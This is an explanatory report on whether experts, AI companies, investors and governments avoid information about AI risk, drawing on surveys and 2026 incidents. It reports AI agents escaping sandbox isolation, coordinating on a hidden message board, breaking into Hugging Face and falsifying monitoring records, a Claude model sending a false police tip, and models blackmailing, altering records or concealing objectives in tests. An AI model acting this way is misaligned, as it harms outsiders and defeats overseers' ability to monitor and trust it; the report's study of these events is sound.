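People might also judge the risk to be low because they have never encountered the arguments for worrying. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses.

Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may be impossible to control, and they expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

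Many respondents did not fit neatly into either cluster. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone who endorses a public warning about AI may therefore also think that most such warnings go too far.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and those who knew least about it tended to be the least concerned. The correlation between familiarity and thinking the risks were overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

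Scalable oversight means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Part of this gap probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the term from their work. If they made up eight of the roughly 26 people who knew the term, and none of them agreed, the share among the other 18 would be about 22%.

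#### Not knowing or not wanting to know

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Scepticism could also lead to unfamiliarity, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to study it. Information avoidance would produce the same correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity.

The awareness condition could help separate these explanations. A researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence cannot be avoiding it, but one who knows the name and has read no further might be avoiding the idea, might be saving time, or might have decided from a summary that it was silly. Field's headline figure of 63% unfamiliar with the idea combines people who had never heard of it with people who had only heard of it, so it cannot show how many could have been avoiding it.

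The AI Impacts survey gives a reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains much. It asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about this only a little or very little gave a median 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. Having thought about a subject is different from knowing its technical terms, but researchers who had hardly considered AI risk evidently did not dismiss it.

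#### When people hear the case

Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. One was an ordinary news article, and the others included a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

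The other 24 had dropped out by then and may have been bored or busy. Field assigned the passages at random, so comparing how many people quit on reaching each one would roughly test for avoidance. If the passages were equally long and people quit at the warnings more often than at the news article, dislike of the subject would be a plausible reason.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 50 minutes discussing counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin and taking audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of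 the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

The change in the median exaggerates the shift, because respondents chose from broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most, with nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

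The newcomers' response suggests that some people have lower estimates because they have not heard the arguments. It does not show that the arguments are right, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who dread the subject would probably not have attended.

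### What developers overlook

Developers can also miss dangers in their own products unintentionally. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision. The developers were alert to risks that could make a product fail; one had an agent that tried to find and delete a computer's root folder. They paid less attention to wider effects, such as job losses.

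Nine of the 35 said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities, and one described having "zero resources available". Eight said that hype made it hard to tell what agents could do, and therefore which risks were worth addressing. These reasons could explain a blind spot without any wish to stay ignorant.

Developers faced other obstacles after they had noticed a risk. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that safeguards required, and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen said they had limited control over a risk, often because another team had built the component. One described himself as "the tech guy" and said that regulation was "not really my concern". That may accurately describe his job, but no team will examine the problem if they all give the same answer.

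The theory of dread predicts that people will avoid dangers they do not know how to fix. Some of these developers instead gave a risk higher priority because nobody yet understood how to prevent it. But their example was an agent leaking confidential data, which is much less frightening than losing control of a superintelligence.

Interviews are a poor way to detect avoidance, because few people would tell an interviewer that they preferred not to know something, and some would not realise it themselves. Lee and colleagues also recruited only developers who had already worked on reducing the risks of their agents, which probably excluded those least interested in risk. Their results make lack of guidance a plausible explanation for many oversights at a large software company, but they cannot rule out avoidance at a frontier AI company.

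### The same charge against the worried

Critics can attribute both low and high estimates of AI risk to personal motives. A developer with a low estimate may own shares in the company, while a safety researcher with a high estimate may have grants, a reputation for foresight and worried friends. Soares, for example, has a book to sell. Almost everyone has some motive for what they believe, so critics on either side need separate evidence that a motive affected someone's judgement.

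Field's results show that the accusation of avoiding information can easily be turned on the people who make it. He asked people to rate their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Group | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Industry | 3.57 |
| Academics | 3.27 |
| Safety researchers | 1.57 |

Industry respondents differ only slightly from academics, although the difference should be clear if working in industry makes people dismiss the risk. Safety researchers are the outliers, which a critic could attribute to their motives, but a simpler explanation is that worried people are more likely to choose that career. The sample had at most 18 people from industry and about ten safety researchers, so even the averages are uncertain.

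Before we look at any particular person, bias towards low estimates of the risk is somewhat more likely than bias towards high ones. Shares in a frontier company can be worth far more than a research grant, and nearly everyone would prefer to believe that AI will not kill them. But some worried people may enjoy feeling that they have seen what others missed, which could bias their estimates upwards.

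People can also disagree this much without anyone reasoning badly. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

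Nobody can check such forecasts yet, so disagreement about them could be honest or could come from wishful thinking. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about motives, and the reasons someone gives on a podcast may not be the ones that convinced them.

Testing whether people's risk estimates change with their interests would give better evidence. Researchers could survey applicants to a frontier AI company, then survey them again a year later and compare those it hired with those it narrowly rejected. If the new employees had become much less worried, their stake in the company might be the reason. But they would also have learned more about the technology, so the researchers should show both groups the same new evidence and check whether the employees give less weight specifically to bad results.

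### How a survey could measure avoidance

None of these surveys directly measured whether people avoid information about AI risk. They asked what people believed or knew, and Field also gave participants something to read, but none offered a specific piece of bad news and recorded who declined to see it.

A survey could test for information avoidance by offering each developer a one-page summary of a real safety test on the kind of model they build. It would tell a random half that the result was reassuring and the other half that it was worrying. If the two pages were equally long and equally relevant to their work, lack of time should affect both groups equally, so fewer people opening the worrying page would suggest avoidance. Including researchers with no stake in AI would show whether developers behave differently from them.

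The experiment would need many more people than Field's 111. If 60% opened the reassuring page and 50% the worrying one, a gap that large would often arise by chance among 111 people, but rarely among 800. At the AI Impacts response rate of about 15%, recruiting 800 would require inviting more than 5,000.

The survey invitation would have to be vague, because people who avoid the subject would skip a survey obviously about it. AI Impacts described its 2023 survey as being about "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Evidently few researchers quit because of the questions about extinction, though answering a question is less threatening than learning that your own product failed a test.

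This method would not work for the heads of the frontier companies. There are too few of them for a statistical comparison, and an executive who suspected someone was recording her choice would have a strong reason to open the page.

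## What AI companies did with warnings about their own systems

Only a few people run the frontier AI companies, so the best evidence about them is how those companies responded to warnings. In the best-documented episodes, the companies noticed trouble late or underestimated it. Nobody has yet shown that a leader avoided information in the strict sense.

### Complaints about OpenAI before 2026

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for checks that had once taken months. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and attributed the shorter testing times reported in 2025 partly to automated tests.

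Both reports fit the race explanation well. Longer testing delays a release, so a company can cut a test short without trying to avoid the result. It would look more like avoidance if OpenAI had shortened only the tests most likely to bring bad news.

Other complaints were about what OpenAI let its researchers publish. Around half of its safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo, one of those who left, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks, and he thought the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what could be published (Fortune, 2024). Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who also left that year, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons.

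If these accounts are accurate, they describe secrecy rather than information avoidance, because a company can suppress a finding only after someone has made it. Secrecy may still lead to ignorance later if the people most interested in a danger quit because they cannot publish on it.

### The signs before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software, partly to decide what safeguards they needed. AI agents in these tests got around the controls that isolated them from one another and from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had already seen signs of trouble, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reported one of these signs, an alert on 27 June, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

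| Date | What OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The people who led the response in July did not know about the board or see what it meant. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board. | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. |
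| 4–8 July | The agents' activity put an internal service out of action. | Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed the tests. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity. | OpenAI began stopping the tests, connected the activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face. |

The break-in took place between the events in the last two rows, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the hack while it was happening, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

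The on-call staff investigated the June warning, so they did not avoid it. They may have shown normalcy bias, or they may have made a reasonable guess that turned out badly. If one such alert in 200 is serious, someone who lets every test continue will be right 99.5% of the time. But if a pause costs $50,000 and a missed break-in does $20 million of damage, continuing has an expected loss of $100,000, so pausing is the better choice. Staff who considered only whether the alert was probably harmless could have judged the odds correctly and still made the wrong decision.

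According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know what the internal team had seen in May, so they do not meet the awareness condition. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found the company becoming more siloed before she left in 2024. If that continued, it could explain why one team's observation did not reach another for about six weeks. NASA had a similar problem with the space shuttle Columbia, when engineers' worst fears did not reach managers.

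#### The monitors that were switched off

OpenAI also had AI systems that read its models' written reasoning and flagged anything dangerous. They monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

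This part of the episode most resembles information avoidance. Someone at OpenAI presumably knew that the agents' reasoning was saved and that software could search it. But monitoring costs money because it uses computing power, and people may not have realized that a test for one danger also needed monitoring for another. An email rejecting a proposal to monitor the tests would be much stronger evidence of avoidance, particularly if the sender gave a reason other than cost.

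OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests of this kind on its stronger models. This is weak evidence of its motives before the break-in, because the break-in made monitoring look far more valuable than it had in June.

#### What OpenAI did afterwards

For the first few weeks, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was studying the incident carefully or hoping it would go away. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the company disclosed its role, Brockman avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August, so at least some of the earlier silence was due to secrecy or unfinished work.

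Some people suspected that OpenAI's first announcement was a publicity stunt. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that it was "very obviously" public relations first and an apology second. A story about an AI clever enough to break into another company does advertise the AI, but a desire for publicity does not easily explain why OpenAI then put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, or why it admitted that its own training may have rewarded the models for similar cheating.

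OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", the kind of description that made people more cautious in the near-miss experiments. Its accounts of its own response differed slightly. In its technical report, as quoted by Axios, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post the same day it wrote that they should have triggered one.

### What METR could and could not see

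OpenAI also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI relies on records of its models' actions to monitor them. Agents had also tried to falsify these records, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

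The investigators' visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them a more complete set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier ones. A company that wanted to know as little as possible would be very unlikely to do this.

OpenAI, however, chose the dates and could remove any information that was not already public. METR states that, apart from removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

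A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of METR's review and allowed data from only one week. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. The senator's complaint about a single week of data is therefore roughly right for the transcripts METR read, though not for the agreed period.

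The agreement excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation process. These exclusions matter more to the question of avoidance than the dates do, because METR could learn a lot about what the agents did but little about what people at OpenAI knew in May or why staff let the tests continue in June.

METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months.

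Together, the terms look more like secrecy than avoidance, because OpenAI let outsiders learn bad news about its agents but controlled how much they could pass on.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni had also worked on it, and Wang was a programme manager. The two sides disagree about the reason (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

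OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. The company later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had access for recruiting work and had asked IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about whether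 OpenAI could still monitor its newest model, Astra. They also said they feared the company would use their dismissal to restrict outside auditors.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real rule about confidential material while doing useful safety work, and a manager who dislikes that work may enforce the rule more strictly than usual. To tell the two accounts apart, it would help to know whether OpenAI had fired people in other departments for similar breaches, and what access METR got afterwards.

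Neither account shows that a leader declined information. If Korbak is right, the dispute was about information leaving the company, and its leaders already had that information. Whatever the motive was, the dismissals could still reduce what those leaders hear in future. Suppose three engineers independently notice the same fault. If each has an 80% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is 0.8%. If fear of dismissal lowers each engineer's chance to 60%, the chance that nobody reports the fault rises to 6.4%.

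In August 2026, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change worried outsiders. It would be a sign of avoidance if the tests had stopped or become easier to pass, but it may make little difference if the other groups run the same tests and can report to the same people.

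### Anthropic and the false police tip

On 9 October 2026, the day OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes how Anthropic's Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted forms they should not have, and got around restrictions on data.

In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a form claiming to remember someone "matching the description", though the site contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company had told the model not to log in or enter personal data but had not prohibited submitting forms. The tip was marked as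 spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, or on 8 October by its own account. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days.

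The company could presumably have found the tip in its records during the 72 days, but there is no sign that anyone knew it was there, so the awareness condition is not met. Anthropic says it spent the remaining nine days on a technical review. A shorter review would have been better for the police, who could have checked their files in minutes, but the company did not refuse to look at what it had found.

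#### Searching again

By the end of July, Anthropic knew in general that its tests could harm outsiders. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting files to share with METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

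Anthropic could have stopped after its first search if it had wanted only reassurance. Its second search was more than 3,000 times as large, which is good evidence that it was willing to look. However, the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic held the evidence, and staff found it because they were preparing files for an outside evaluator. The first search also came to light nine days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, so that disclosure may have prompted it.

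#### Turning off the internet

After finding the false tip and the other cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It changed its plans in response to a bad finding, as a leader who honestly judges the risk should. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also accepted that training its models to behave well is not yet enough on its own.

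Running tests without internet access protects outsiders, but it cannot reveal how a model treats real websites, so Anthropic knows less about its models for a while. Someone who saw only that the company had stopped running certain tests might mistake this precaution for information avoidance.

Anthropic also interpreted its own findings, judging that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that Haiku was producing example text, not trying to deceive the police. Both claims are plausible, but the company would also like them to be true. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, told TechCrunch that the voluntary disclosure was encouraging but showed why independent outsiders need to verify such claims.

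### Google, Meta and xAI

Other companies have published less about their own models. The most systematic comparison for 2025 is the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In its summer edition, the institute assessed seven companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received a D overall.

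Google and xAI released important models before publishing safety reports on them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August.

A test report published after a system's release is weak evidence that the company avoided information. The company may have finished the tests before the release and been slow to write them up, or it may have run them only after critics complained. The test dates would show which happened, but readers usually see only the publication date. If no report appears, the company may have decided that testing was not worth the time, which would not count as avoidance because the definition excludes tests skipped because of the effort involved.

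In 2026, all of these companies except xAI had incidents to explain. Axios reports that Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. According to Bot Mutiny's account of The Verge's reporting, Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites during a security test in May, and Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says that the model stopped each time. If Google already knew this when the newspaper approached it, it had examined the incident without disclosing it.

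### Paying for bad news

Companies also spend money trying to make their own models misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025), the safety report for its Claude 4 models, included the company's first detailed assessment of whether a model had harmful aims or habits. Its researchers have since published simulations in which leading models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. In more recent case studies, Anthropic describes models altering records, hiding a change to a program and steering a human colleague.

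The UK government's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 and reported in August 2026 that the model had gone beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic later examined the transcripts itself and published the results in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report.

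One Anthropic experiment closely resembled what AI leaders are accused of doing. Researchers simulated a launch in which a new model seemed to have failed a safety test and a fictional Amodei rejected the evidence. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that Claude kept raising the alarm after he told it to stop. The scenario does not show what the real Amodei would do, but his staff were evidently free to study a chief executive who ignores bad news.

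These findings are strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that companies do not want to know about any dangers in their models. They are weaker evidence against the marketing explanation, since an alarming result can make a product sound powerful. But the false police tip made Claude look careless and did not advertise its abilities.

#### Results that Anthropic left out

When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, it chose not to report the full results of its tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company explained that the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, so its behaviour might not reflect what it would do in a real situation.

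A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. If so, the results Anthropic left out would have reassured readers, which makes the omission look less like concealment. Anthropic also gave a reason for distrusting those results. A case where the model recognised the test and behaved badly anyway would be a stronger test of Anthropic's honesty.

#### Faults that engineers can fix

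Much of the published research concerns faults that engineers can fix, as the theory of dread predicts. For example, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the blackmail tests, so it had a remedy to offer along with the bad news.

The companies have also asked whether people can control such systems at all, though their answers tend to be reassuring. In a risk report of more than 60 pages, Anthropic (2025) examined whether its models of that summer might act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe, and argued that the risk was not significant. Because Anthropic was assessing its own models, readers have to judge whether it would have published the opposite conclusion. OpenAI came closer to publishing such a conclusion in August 2026, when it wrote that incidents in which people lose control of current models are already possible.

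AI leaders have privately discussed how the public might revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026). If the report is right, it counts against the idea that they never think about catastrophe or privately dismiss it. But planning for public anger is different from studying how likely the catastrophe is. Lehman's analysts also described a meltdown in detail, and they gave it a 5% chance.

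### Questions that nobody asked

A published finding proves that someone ran a test, but when nothing is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the company never ran the test, ran it and found nothing, or found something and kept quiet. If the company never ran it, employees have no result to leak. At most, there might be a rejected proposal or someone's memory of a meeting.

Judging companies by how many problems they disclose can reward those that investigate least. Suppose one company examines 1,000 test runs and another examines 100, and 2% of the runs at each contain a serious problem. If both publish everything they find, the first will report about 20 problems and the second about two. The second will seem safer, although its models are no better and it knows less about them.

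Employees can provide some evidence of what their leaders prefer not to ask. The Jerusalem Post reports that current and former staff of AI companies, in videos collected by the non-profit Palisade Research, said their employers celebrated people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described the companies as racing "kind of blindfolded". Such unequal recognition would make employees less likely to propose an unwelcome test. A leader might then never need to refuse one, though that would not show that the leader wanted this outcome.

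Axios reported that by late August 2026, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Internal messages and sworn testimony from such investigations could reveal whether the on-call staff told their managers about the June alert, and whether anyone had asked for the monitors and been refused. The investigations may not settle what OpenAI's leaders should have foreseen. In TEPCO's case, Japanese judges disagreed about what the company's leaders should have foreseen.

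Legal investigations could also make later cases harder to study. An executive who has seen lawyers read a rival's messages may decide not to commission a study that might later be used to prove what she knew.

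## What investors and governments did with warnings about AI

Investors and governments could slow AI by withholding money or permission, but they depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the danger. By late 2026 they had heard many warnings, some from the companies themselves, and had done little in response. Few seem to have refused to listen. More often they thought the danger was small, disagreed about the remedy or could not check what they heard.

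### Which risks large companies mention

In October 2026, Saeri and colleagues at MIT published *Unmitigated?*, a study of public documents from 200 large companies. They chose the 100 with the highest market value and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used an AI model to find and classify passages on 24 AI risks. People then checked every classification. The researchers invited the companies to correct mistakes or send missing documents, but only 16 replied.

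Of the 100 largest companies, 32% mentioned no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The risks that companies mentioned were mostly familiar. In the table below, misalignment means that an AI system acts against the goals of the people who design or use it.

| AI risk | Mentioned by the 100 largest companies | Mentioned by the 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 19% |
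| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them (85%) mentioned discrimination, but only two (15%) mentioned misalignment. Developers were still more likely to mention misalignment than the other 87 companies, none of which did. Because there are so few developers, one more mention would have raised their share from 15% to 23%.

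Saeri and colleagues caution that a company may study a risk and deal with it without mentioning it publicly, perhaps to keep an advantage over its competitors, while another may mention a risk and do nothing about it. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek because they are not listed on a stock exchange. The study therefore covers few of the leaders whose warnings prompted the charge of avoidance.

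Companies are silent about these risks largely because they write annual reports for shareholders and tend to report risks that could affect their own finances. A discrimination lawsuit would hurt the company being sued, but most of the harm from an AI system that escaped control would fall on people outside it. Consistent with this, companies were more likely to mention a risk if their sector was vulnerable to it, but no more likely if the 272 experts in the earlier Delphi study had held them responsible for dealing with it.

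### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic was much more explicit when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

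Some of the other admissions are more specific, and so more useful to an investor. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

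In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic still played down the danger. He complains that it mentioned extinction only briefly, treated alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem and tried to sound like a normal business. He also points out that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

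Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that nobody told them, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. They do slightly weaken the claim that such warnings are marketing, because a company has no obvious commercial reason to tell investors that it may become worse at measuring the safety of its own product.

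Investors may not have read much of Anthropic's risk section. It has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Reading it at 240 words a minute would take nearly five hours, so an investor who skipped it may have lacked the time. But newspapers immediately quoted the sentence about existential risk, so anyone who followed the sale could easily have learned of the general danger.

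An investor who reads the warning and then buys the shares is not avoiding information either. One investor's refusal to buy would hardly change the chance of a catastrophe, and the shares could be very profitable if no catastrophe happens.

### How shareholders voted

Shareholders can ask a company for information by putting a proposal to a vote. Many of these proposals request a report, so voting against one can amount to declining information. Shareholders filed eight proposals about AI at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart in 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). The one at IBM won 2.4% of the vote.

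At Alphabet, Google's parent company, all ten shareholder proposals on AI and other subjects also failed. But one class of Alphabet stock carries ten votes per share, so the result is a poor guide to what most investors wanted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that a proposal to give every share one vote, which won 31% of the vote, would have won 96% without those shares.

Some shareholder proposals never reached a ballot. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, used to give their view on whether a company could leave a proposal out. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) explains that they effectively stopped doing this for the 2026 season. The number of proposals on all subjects fell from 951 to about 789.

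The change seems to have mattered at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). When a request for information never reaches a vote, we can't conclude that shareholders declined it.

Large investors pressed for some information about AI. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a coalition managing $1.15 trillion asked Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that even the leading developers accept that AI's risks may be existential, but the group instead asked Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle how much money their AI products earn and how much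 they would have to earn to justify the spending.

That request makes sense for a group that exists to protect investors' returns. It also suggests that an investor can write one line about extinction and then focus entirely on revenue without refusing any information. A vote on whether a company should publish its evidence about loss of control would test avoidance better, especially if the evidence already existed and was easy to publish.

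### Why prices reveal little about extinction

Market prices might be a better guide to what investors believe than their votes, because somebody loses money when a price is wrong. Investors who want a return of 4% a year will pay $67.56 for a bond that pays $100 in ten years. If they start to believe there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, the bond is worth 10% less to them. Its price falls to $60.80, and its yield (the annual return at that price) rises to 5.1%.

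Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, predict that interest rates in general, after allowing for inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to kill them or to make them rich. Either belief gives people less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. A rise alone would therefore not show which outcome investors expected.

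Comparing the prices of different assets does not solve the problem. Suppose a share will make a single payment on the same date as the bond and would cost $30 today if there were no risk of extinction. The 10% chance of extinction reduces its price to $27, but the bond still costs about 2.25 times as much as the share. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the price ratio of any two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect if people survive and still value money.

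An investor who feared extinction more than everyone else would therefore gain nothing by swapping the bond for the share. She could borrow money and spend it now, but only as much as lenders allow. She could also bet that interest rates will rise, but she would profit only if other investors came to share her fear in time for her to collect. Michael Burry did not have this problem when he bet against mortgages, because he could spend his winnings after the crash.

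#### What happened when companies released new models

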